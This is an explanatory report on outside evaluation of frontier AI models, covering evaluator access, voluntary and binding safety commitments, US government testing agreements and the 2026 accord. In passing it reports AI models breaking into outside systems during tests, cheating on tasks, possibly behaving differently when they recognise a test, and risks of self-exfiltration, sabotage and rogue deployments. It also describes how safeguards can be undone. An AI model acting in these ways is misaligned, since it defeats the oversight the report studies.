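# Voluntary and binding safety commitments by AI companies: who controls what evaluators see, when they see it, and what changes as a result

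## What outside evaluation of AI models is, and what makes a commitment binding

In an outside evaluation, people not employed by an AI company test its models or examine its safety practices. Most outside evaluations concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier while its performance is no more than a year behind the best available. Evaluators typically check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or attack a computer network, and whether it might escape its developer's control. Companies also run such tests themselves and publish the results in a system card, a report on a model's testing and safeguards, which often includes outsiders' findings.

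Outsiders can test an AI model before release only if the company consents, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). The company therefore has a say in who tests, what they see and what they may publish. Some companies have promised to use that power in particular ways. Such a promise is a voluntary commitment if no outside body can legally punish the company for breaking it. A binding requirement is a duty that an outside body can enforce by establishing that a company has breached it and penalising the company.

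### Where testing fits in a model's life

Training a frontier model can take months, and the developer saves snapshots of it, called checkpoints, along the way. An outsider with access to a checkpoint could test the model before anyone uses it. Early testing is useful because a capable model may do damage long before its release. Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, wrote that "a smart misaligned model will cause harm during training or internal evals already". A misaligned model is one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Axios reported that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a safety test in July 2026.

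The next stage is internal deployment, when the company uses its own model, for instance to write code or run experiments. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by the nonprofit evaluator METR, describes three dangers at this stage: someone may steal the model, an employee may misuse it, and the model itself may sabotage research or copy itself out of the company's systems. A test shortly before public release comes too late for any of these. METR therefore asked companies to test for dangerous capabilities before wide internal use at the latest.

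Outside evaluators have since gained access to some internal models, though only after the companies were using AI agents widely. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it highly robust. METR intends to repeat the exercise periodically, regardless of when the companies release their models.

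Pre-deployment testing, done before a model's public release, is still the usual arrangement. METR noted that it suits cars and toys because their main danger is to the buyer. METR also considers it probably necessary for AI, since it can stop criminals from getting a dangerous tool through a public service.

After release, outsiders can test what the public can use. They do not need the developer's permission if the model is open-weight, meaning the developer has published its trained parameters. Of the fifteen evaluation reports listed in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, twelve involved the developer, and the other three concerned the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models. However, Brundage and colleagues point out that a company may keep its most dangerous systems for internal use, or give versions with fewer guardrails only to selected customers, so people who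 test only public products would miss them.

Companies publish their own testing schedules in safety frameworks, which are policies on which model capabilities call for which safeguards and when the company would halt. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers twelve frameworks, nine of which address when or how often the company will test.

### The evaluators

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies whether developers are on track to lose control of AI agents. It relies on donations and accepts no money from AI companies, though it uses large amounts of free model access that they provide. Apollo Research, another specialist organisation, is best known for testing whether models deceive the people overseeing them.

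The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is the British government body that tests AI models. When it was founded, the government described it as the first state-backed organisation devoted to advanced AI safety in the public interest. It now has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff.

Its American counterpart is part of the Commerce Department. The government founded it as the US AI Safety Institute, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in 2026 renamed it the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the title of its official NIST page. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to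 ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

Commercial firms also build and run tests. Scale AI worked with CAISSI to produce a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for chemistry risks, as described in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). EquiStamp, a smaller company, takes commissions for cybersecurity tests.

Outside evaluators are not employed by the company whose models they evaluate, but they can differ in how independent they are. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published an open letter in 2026 on embedded evaluation, in which outsiders work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, objects that many of the twelve share board members, advisers and charitable funders, and have close ties to the industry.

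### Testing a model and auditing a company

A test measures what a model does, while in an audit, an auditor checks a company's claims or conduct against a stated standard and gives a verdict. For example, a tester might learn that a model can write working attack code. An auditor would also ask whether the company guards the model against theft, and whether the people who approved its release had seen the test result. Brundage and colleagues argue against assessing the model alone, because risk arises from how software, hardware and management interact.

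After some people took METR for an auditor, it wrote in 2024 that "We should not be considered to have 'audited' GPT-4 or Claude." It had worked under a non-disclosure agreement, with neither a right nor a duty to report its findings to anyone outside the companies, and nobody had formally committed to considering its results when deciding on release. Its access was also too limited for an audit. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, the Alignment Research Center, of which METR was then a part, could not fine-tune the model (train it further for particular tasks) and never had the version that OpenAI released. The released version could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems, and both abilities affect what a model could do on its own.

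Evaluators' access has since improved. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it had access to the final version, a version without the usual guardrails, and the model's raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. METR still told readers not to treat the work as "robust formal oversight or accountability". The added access improved the test, but OpenAI kept a legal right to block some of the conclusions.

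An outsider can also review the company's own risk assessment, which falls between testing and auditing. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. Such a reviewer can find faults in the company's reasoning, but the company has chosen the questions.

### The decisions that shape an evaluation

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own outside reviewers, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). This gives each company leverage over reviewers who also want to test its next model. "You have to stay on their good side", the former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios. METR has described how this affected its Frontier Risk Report. It left out some unflattering claims that it thought neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it set a relatively high bar for contesting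 the companies' deletions.

A company also has legitimate reasons to be selective about evaluators. Anyone who learns about an unreleased model could leak that information, and companies fear that embedded evaluators will pass secrets to a rival. Evaluators can reduce that risk. METR (2026), for example, sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and at the strictest level its staff refer to unreleased models by codename.

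Evaluators can have different levels of access to a model. With black-box access, they see only its inputs and outputs. White-box access adds its internal workings, and grey-box access falls in between, for example by including the chain of thought. Evaluators may also need a safeguards-off version, in which the developer has reduced or removed refusals and filters, because they learn little about what a model could do if it refuses to answer. NIST reports that developers frequently supply such versions to CAISI. Withholding access prevents evaluators from finding some problems, but it also protects a company's methods from competitors. A rival could train its own model on leaked reasoning text, and a thief could run stolen weights without safeguards. Even Brundage and colleagues, who want much deeper access for auditors, accept that many details are legitimately confidential.

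The company also decides which version the evaluator tests and for how long. Some testers told Axios that they now get days where they once had weeks, often through a single connection with a usage cap that they share with other testers. Short access helps the company keep its release date, but evaluators find less when they are hurried. Interpreting results also takes time. METR tried to estimate the length of the software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the model's cheating as failure and more than 270 if it counted cheating as success, and METR trusted neither number. The company's argument for speed is partly commercial, since a competitor may release first. Brundage and colleagues partly concede this argument, noting that if only some companies take on the burden of scrutiny,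 the careful ones lose ground to the others.

Publication has caused the most open dispute. Editorial control is the power to change or block an evaluator's conclusions, whereas redaction removes only confidential details. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September 2026 that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. However, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies had sought significant control over publication. The companies say they are worried about trade secrets, and METR itself calls it very reasonable for a developer to check a report for them. But the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger, so a company redacting in good faith can still remove part of a conclusion.

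Finally, someone must decide what happens after a finding. Remediation means whatever a company changes in a model, its safeguards or its release plan in response. If the decision stays with the company, it can release the model on schedule regardless of what the evaluator found. It may also have grounds to doubt the finding, or to keep a repair quiet because announcing it would show attackers where to look. Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined 179 findings of significant risk and, for 154 of them, located no specific, proportionate response publicly credited to the finding. Some companies may have fixed problems without announcing it. Brundage and colleagues cite safety issues that UK AISI and CAISI found and that developers addressed before release.

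### Degrees of bindingness

A company's promise to give up some of these powers can take several forms. They differ in who can establish that the company broke its promise and in what happens to the company as a result.

| Form | Who can establish a breach | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | Anyone who can observe the conduct, if the wording is precise enough | Reputation and political goodwill |
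| Company policy | Staff, and outsiders as far as the company discloses what it did | Reputation, unless a law requires compliance |
| Memorandum with a government | The signatories, and others only if they can read the text | Strained relations with the agency |
| Contract | The parties, before a court or arbitrator | Damages, a court order or loss of access |
| Statute | A regulator, prosecutor or court | Fines or orders |

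Companies can break a pledge with little consequence, even when the breach is easy to see. Sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. By METR's count, twelve companies had published one by December 2025, so at least eight of the twenty signatories had not. More recently, six AI companies signed the White House accord, a non-binding safety agreement, on 29 September 2026.

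Company policies tend to be more specific. Of the twelve frameworks METR reviewed, nine include conditions for halting a deployment and eight include conditions for halting development. All twelve also allow for revisions, so a company that expects to miss a commitment can often rewrite it first.

Memoranda and similar agreements with governments have a different weakness, which is secrecy. The White House completed a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 and did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether a company was following it.

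A contract is legally enforceable, but its terms may mostly favour the company. The agreement for GPT-5.6 Sol required METR to keep OpenAI's secrets and submit its report for approval. In the Frontier Risk Report exercise, any company could withdraw silently, without breaching any obligation, before it approved the use of its non-public information. Brundage and colleagues write that developers usually negotiate such terms case by case and rarely make them public. Members of the public have no standing to enforce them.

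A statute can make a company's own safety policy legally binding. California's Senate Bill 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The company still writes the framework itself, but breaching it becomes a breach of law, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

Older laws can also give a public pledge some force. US consumer-protection law forbids deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission has long applied it to companies that break their published privacy promises. The process is slow. The commission accused Facebook of this in 2011 and finalised a settlement in 2012, but did not impose the $5 billion penalty until 2019, for violating that settlement. Securities law can apply to a false statement about safety testing if it misled investors on something that mattered to their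 decisions. Both laws are harder to enforce against a company that made a promise sincerely and later dropped it than against one that lied from the start.

Voluntary practice may also affect what courts and legislators later expect. Brundage and colleagues describe early norms on access and disclosure as "soft law" that shapes what formal oversight can realistically demand. The standard of care for deploying frontier AI is still unsettled, and they expect a credible independent audit to help a company sued for negligence show that it acted reasonably.

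## The agreements AI companies have made with governments, and how well they keep them

Between July 2023 and December 2026, leading AI companies made several safety agreements with governments, most of them with the United States. All are voluntary, and a company can usually stop taking part. Some of the promises are precise enough for the public to check, but others are so vague or secret that no outsider can tell whether a company has kept them.

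### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight safety commitments to President Joe Biden's administration. According to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), they agreed to test their systems before release, partly through independent experts, and to share information about risks with governments and with each other. They promised to protect the weights (trained parameters) of unreleased models against theft, and to help outsiders find and report flaws. They also promised to develop ways of marking AI-generated content, publish their systems' capabilities and limitations, research harms to society, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, signed in September 2023. Apple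 joined in July 2024, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024).

The July commitments covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, which excluded GPT-4 and Claude 2. The September commitments covered models more powerful than the signing company's own best model at the time.

Nobody had the job of checking whether the companies kept the commitments, and there was no penalty for breaking them. The White House called them "an important bridge to government action", and the companies intended to follow them until regulations on the same issues came into force. Biden issued an executive order on AI that autumn, but the next administration rescinded it. The commitments remain in place, and Congress has not passed a law to replace them.

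### How the companies scored

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, graded all sixteen signatories. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' exact words, and looked for evidence in each company's own publications up to the end of 2024. A company earned a point if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

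| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

The average score was 53%. The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier developers. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed that September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something before the scoring, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If they are right, the scores partly reflect which companies were willing to sign early and are weaker evidence of what signing changed.

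The companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero, and none got a perfect score. The average is given as 17% in the paper's abstract and 22.9% in its results section. With eleven zeros and no perfect scores, it cannot exceed 21%, so the lower figure is probably correct.

The companies also did badly on several commitments that involve outside scrutiny. They scored an average of 34% for helping outsiders report flaws, for example by paying rewards, and eight companies scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, and only their red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses) covered every type of risk in the commitments.

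The highest average, 92%, was for marking AI-generated audio and images, but half of the companies received those points automatically because they made no models that produce audio or images. The other eight averaged 84%.

### What public documents cannot show

A company can keep a promise without publishing evidence of it, and only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A zero for weight security could therefore mean that a company has poor security, or that it has good security but does not want to publish details that could help thieves. Wang and colleagues accept that full openness about security could undermine it. They also note that at least one company earned each of the three security points, so the others could probably disclose more.

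The scores can also be too high. Wang and colleagues used only what companies chose to publish and excluded leaks, journalism and outside analysis, so each company had considerable control over its own grade. They also gave credit for a constructive step even if the company did something else that undermined it. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some child abuse material.

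Internal decisions are even harder to see. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, recounts a September 2026 New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The newspaper had seen company emails. A researcher who read only OpenAI's own publications would be unlikely to discover this.

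Wang and colleagues also could not tell whether the commitments had changed companies' behaviour. A company that tested its models before 2023 and kept doing so earned the same point as one that started testing because it had signed. To distinguish these cases, they suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what they did in response.

Some of the commitments were hard to grade. For example, the companies committed to "empowering trust and safety teams" and "advancing privacy" without saying what would count as doing so. The two scorers initially agreed on 76% of the combinations, and Wang and colleagues name ambiguous wording as a main cause of the disagreements.

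### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The companies that signed the Seoul summit's commitments in May 2024 or later made a promise that was easier to check. Each would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In it, the company had to explain what level of risk it would consider intolerable and how it would stay below that level, if necessary by not developing or releasing a model. The signatories included companies from China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

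Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework. By METR's count, at least eight of the twenty signatories still had none ten months after the deadline, and the agreement set no penalty for missing it.

Even so, a majority of the signatories published frameworks that gave outsiders something specific to hold them to. But outsiders can't tell from the number of published frameworks whether the companies follow them. Each company decides for itself which risks are intolerable, and an outsider would usually need internal test results to know whether a model posed such a risk. The companies agreed to share more detail with trusted bodies, such as their home governments, but only "as appropriate".

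### Testing agreements with the Commerce Department

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute, which the government later renamed CAISI. The memoranda gave the institute access to major new models before and after their release. Wang and colleagues considered these two documents the only public evidence that any of the sixteen companies was sharing non-public information with the US government.

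NIST announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, and said that both earlier agreements had been "renegotiated" to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. It did not list the terms that changed. The Next Web reports that the plan gives the centre the lead on assessing national security risks, and that the centre's focus had already moved from safety research towards standards and national security.

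The new agreements cover testing before release, further assessment afterwards, and joint research. Government staff from outside the centre can take part, and some of the testing can happen in classified settings. The Next Web links the expansion to Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026 that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Until the new agreements, the government had no arrangement to test a comparable model from Google, Microsoft or xAI before release.

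Only the companies and the government can verify whether they are keeping these agreements. The Next Web reports that the agreements are not contracts and that a company can withdraw at any time. The centre cannot demand documents or block a release. If a company discovered that its model was dangerous, it could legally decline to submit the model and release it anyway. Refusing might lose the company political goodwill and encourage Congress to regulate, but that threat is weaker under an administration that prefers light regulation.

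The centre's 40-odd evaluations suggest that the companies are submitting models, although NIST did not say how many models they had released without an evaluation. The government's side has been less stable. The centre has fewer than 200 staff, and the White House forced out one director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days.

### The unpublished testing framework of August 2026

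On 2 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that gave officials 60 days to write a framework for reviewing frontier models before release. Companies could submit a model up to 30 days before its release. *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (Tech Times, 2026) reported that the order gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quoted the order's assurance that the framework is not a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

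At the start of August, a White House official said the framework had been ready by its deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). Forlini was less sure that it was final, because the companies that met at the White House on 4 August were reviewing what she called the current draft. Those companies agreed to the arrangement, but the administration said it would not publish the text.

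What the public knows about the framework therefore comes mainly from unnamed sources. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose a national security risk. One person familiar with the briefing told her that neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national-security risk" was clearly defined. The June order lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models qualify, using a process that may be classified. A company could take part in good faith without knowing whether the framework covers its next model.

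The framework also appears to leave out open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that most worry US officials. Some developers of open models were unhappy about this, even though it spares them a review. They fear customers will prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval.

The administration has not explained the secrecy. Forlini suggests that it may have national security reasons, or may not want comments from outside experts. There is a reasonable case for keeping some material secret, since publishing hacking tests would help companies train models to pass them and might give attackers ideas. Those risks would not justify withholding the rules on who takes part, how long a review lasts and what happens afterwards.

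The objections came from people who otherwise disagree about regulation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable federal rules, argued that a rulebook cannot protect the public if only the companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, worried about the burden on companies, called the process a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right wrote to the White House asking it to release the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*).

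Events that summer partly support Thierer's description. In June the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market. It then worked with the company to strengthen the models' security before they became available again. Although the framework may be voluntary on paper, companies know about this case when they decide whether to submit their next model.

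### The White House accord and its deadlines

Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, on 29 September 2026. Reports from December list xAI as SpaceX. The accord followed a series of incidents in which AI models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI gained access to outside systems during testing.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four commitments, which the accord presents as four layers of control. The commitments had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the White House published that evening.

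| Commitment in the accord | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevent it from hacking other systems | Announce a roadmap and timeline by 31 December 2026, and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
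| An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls | Hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent committee of the board that oversees this work and ensures that the company fixes problems | Aim to hold a meeting to review compliance by 31 January 2027 |

The roadmaps will cover cybersecurity and biosecurity, according to The News International (*Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock*, 2026). The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. Daws reported in October that Clayton may let them set up a self-regulatory organisation for this purpose (*CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, 2026).

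The dates make the accord easier to check. By February 2027 the public should know whether each company has announced a roadmap, and probably whether it has hired an auditor. Semafor, which first reported the dates, wrote that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement" (quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026).

The companies and the government have also not fully settled which "key areas" the internal controls must monitor, according to 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on Semafor's. The companies will write their own minimum standards and hire their own auditors. None of the deadlines requires the auditors to finish by a certain date or a company to publish what they find. A company could meet every deadline by signing a contract with an auditor in December and holding a board meeting in January,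 before the auditor had examined anything.

It is also unclear what would happen to a company that missed a deadline. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump described the accord as "morally binding" and that the White House announced no way of enforcing it. When asked about models being used for harm, Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would respond. He did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which has the most experience of holding companies to their public promises. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that in October the task force told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

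### The case for voluntary agreements

Supporters of voluntary agreements argue that they are quick to make and easy to change, that companies are more open with a partner than with a prosecutor, and that all the major US developers are willing to join. Each argument has some support in the record.

#### Speed

A government can reach a voluntary agreement in weeks, whereas legislation often takes years. The accord's signatories are due to have external auditors three months after signing. The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, would be stricter, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) call that "a very, very long wait" given how fast AI is advancing. The Next Web considers the testing agreements the closest thing the United States currently has to federal oversight of frontier models. If the government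 had waited for a law, it might not have tested any of the unreleased models it has seen since 2024.

Companies have been much quicker to sign agreements than to carry them out. Seventeen months after the first White House commitments, the average signatory could show that it had met only about half of the indicators. Many of the Seoul signatories missed their deadline by ten months or more, and the accord had no deadlines for its first nine weeks. Governments can act quickly when they already have binding powers. The export controls on Anthropic's models took effect in the same month that Trump ordered officials to start writing a voluntary framework.

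#### Flexibility

Nobody yet knows the best way to test a frontier model. For example, METR's estimate of the length of tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete varied more than twentyfold depending on how METR counted cheating. If Congress had set a legal limit on that measure, regulators would now be enforcing a number that the evaluators do not trust. Under a voluntary agreement, the parties can drop a bad test as soon as they recognise it. NIST drafted its 2026 agreements to be flexible for this reason, and Wang and colleagues note that voluntary measures let companies try different ways of meeting the same goal.

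The same flexibility lets the parties weaken an agreement, or change its purpose, without telling anyone. The public does not know what OpenAI and Anthropic gained or gave up when they renegotiated their testing agreements. Flexibility can also be hard to distinguish from vagueness. An agreement to monitor undefined "key areas" leaves room for better methods, but also lets a company choose areas where it already does well.

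Congress could require companies to submit to testing and let an agency update the methods, so the law would not have to fix the details. The SAFE AI Act takes roughly this approach, with government-set standards. This would answer much of the objection that testing methods are too immature to require by law, if the agency had enough expert staff to keep the methods current. The recent turnover at CAISI is a reason to doubt that it would.

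#### Candour

A company that expects a regulator to punish it has an incentive to disclose as little as the law allows and to have lawyers check every sentence. It has less to fear from sharing early and unflattering results with a partner that cannot fine it. The testing agreements offer some evidence for this. Developers have given the government unreleased models, often with the safeguards reduced or removed, which they probably would not volunteer to an agency building a case against them. Companies have also disclosed embarrassing incidents. Anthropic, for example, reported four cases in which its Claude models accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation.

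The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and in June 2026 the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's models. Other companies still cooperated with the government afterwards. OpenAI worked closely with it before launching GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google said on 21 July that it had given the government early access to a cybersecurity model. This suggests that companies will keep cooperating with an agency that could act against them. It is weaker evidence that they will stay candid under legal threat, since outsiders cannot see whether the companies became more guarded in what they shared.

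A company's openness with the government also does little for the public if the government keeps the information to itself. The public learned about the ignored warnings at OpenAI from a newspaper.

#### Participation

Companies may be more willing to join an agreement without penalties, and one that every major developer joined could achieve much of what a law would. The Next Web estimates that the five companies with testing agreements account for the vast majority of frontier AI development worldwide. But no single US agreement includes all the large American companies.

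| Company | 2023 commitments | Testing agreement by May 2026 | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | No | No |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | No | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | Yes | No | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | No | Yes | Yes |

Only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI appear in all three columns. Meta had no announced testing agreement in May 2026, and three months later it disclosed that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a safety test. The gaps matter because joining is voluntary, and a company that is careless or has found something alarming in its own model has the strongest reason to stay out. A law would cover that company too, although a US law would have limited reach over developers in China.

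#### A step towards law

Some people who want binding rules have supported voluntary agreements as a first step. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety's *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety* praised the White House commitments and expressed hope that they would lead to binding ones. The accord's signatories disagree about whether it is also a step towards binding rules. Amodei and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, both called it "a start", and its text allows that laws or regulations might eventually make sense, but Trump still opposes federal legislation. The Next Web argues that voluntary testing helps companies avoid regulation, because they can cite their cooperation as proof that nobody needs to compel them.

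There are signs of a move from voluntary practice to law. Three bills before Congress in December 2026, none of which has passed, would create a federal testing regime and let the government block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues write that one of them, the MONITOR Act, would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

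## What evaluators are allowed to see

How much outside testers can learn under a testing agreement depends heavily on what the company shows them. An evaluator with only a chat window can check whether a model answers a dangerous question, but needs more access to learn whether the model has hidden abilities, why it behaved as it did, or whether the company's safeguards work.

### Testing from the outside

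With black-box access, evaluators see only a model's replies, which show whether it does a particular thing when asked in a particular way. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that every audit needs at least this much access because it produces concrete evidence about the specific system being audited. An auditor can easily query an AI system many times without understanding its internal design.

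The argument that black-box access is insufficient goes back to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024). A model can receive so many different inputs that evaluators have to guess which ones matter. They tend to miss failures that only an unusual input triggers, such as a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that appears in response to a specific cue). They also cannot tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter around it. A developer who knows the test questions can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

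These positions are compatible, because black-box access can be both necessary and insufficient. Black-box results match how the system would behave in practice only if the evaluator tests the version that people will use and the model behaves the same way when it recognises a test, although Cen and Alur write that the match is guaranteed. According to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), Apollo Research raised the concern that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which rarely deceived anyone in testing, might behave differently when it recognises a test.

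### What a clean result is worth

Casper and colleagues note that, without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee that a black-box system is safe. But if the tests are independent and resemble real use, a simple calculation shows how much evidence of safety they provide when none of them fails.

Suppose a model passes all *n* tests. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a *p* of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

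| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a million requests, at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

A cap on the number of queries limits what an evaluator can conclude, even if the model never fails a test. An evaluator with a generous allowance can ask 30,000 short questions, but running 30,000 tasks that each take an AI agent several hours would be extremely expensive.

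The bound is also much less reassuring about deliberate misuse, because attackers look for the rare requests that work rather than choosing at random, and they can try again after every refusal.

### Looking inside the model

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. An evaluator who can see the probabilities can calculate how likely the model is to give an exact reply, even a very rare one. If a prompt produces a specific dangerous reply once in 100,000 attempts, an evaluator who only samples 30,000 replies has about a 74% chance of never seeing it. Charnock and colleagues warn that outsiders can also use the probabilities to work out parts of a model's architecture.

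The chain of thought helps an evaluator investigate why a model acted as it did. If a model fails a test of hacking skill, its reasoning text may show whether it lacked the skill, refused, or deliberately held back. All four companies that took part in METR's Frontier Risk Report gave METR access to chains of thought, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. But the text is not a complete record of how the model reached its answer. Casper and colleagues point out that models' explanations of their decisions often do not match their actual reasoning, and a chain of thought may have the same weakness.

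Activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text, help an evaluator determine whether the model has information that its replies do not reveal. Researchers often study them with a probe, a small program trained to recognise a pattern in the activations. Casper and colleagues describe an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to users' politics. The auditor could collect many even-handed replies, but the model might still pander in other conversations. If a probe could not tell from the activations whether users had revealed themselves to be liberal or conservative, that would be stronger evidence that the model does not adjust its answers to their politics.

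Evaluators with full access to the weights can modify the model, which lets them test what it could do if someone stole it or trained it further. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which a small number of harmful examples undid most of a model's safety training. Evaluators can also calculate which changes to an input would make a harmful reply more likely, which is much more efficient than guessing. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using this method on open models.

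Evaluators who can test a model with and without its safeguards can measure what the model could do unprotected and how much the safeguards contribute. Knowing how the safeguards work also helps. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic gave British and American government testers several versions of their safety filters, along with details such as the filters' scores and known vulnerabilities. This access helped the testers identify weaknesses more accurately.

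### Looking inside the company

Information about training helps an evaluator predict what a model may have learned and check whether the test questions were in its training data. It can also reveal problems that would be hard to find by questioning the model. For example, Casper and colleagues describe how researchers found child-abuse-related material in widely used datasets by examining the data. Companies rarely share much about their training data. Charnock and colleagues found no frontier company that had given evaluators more than basic information, such as which topics it had excluded.

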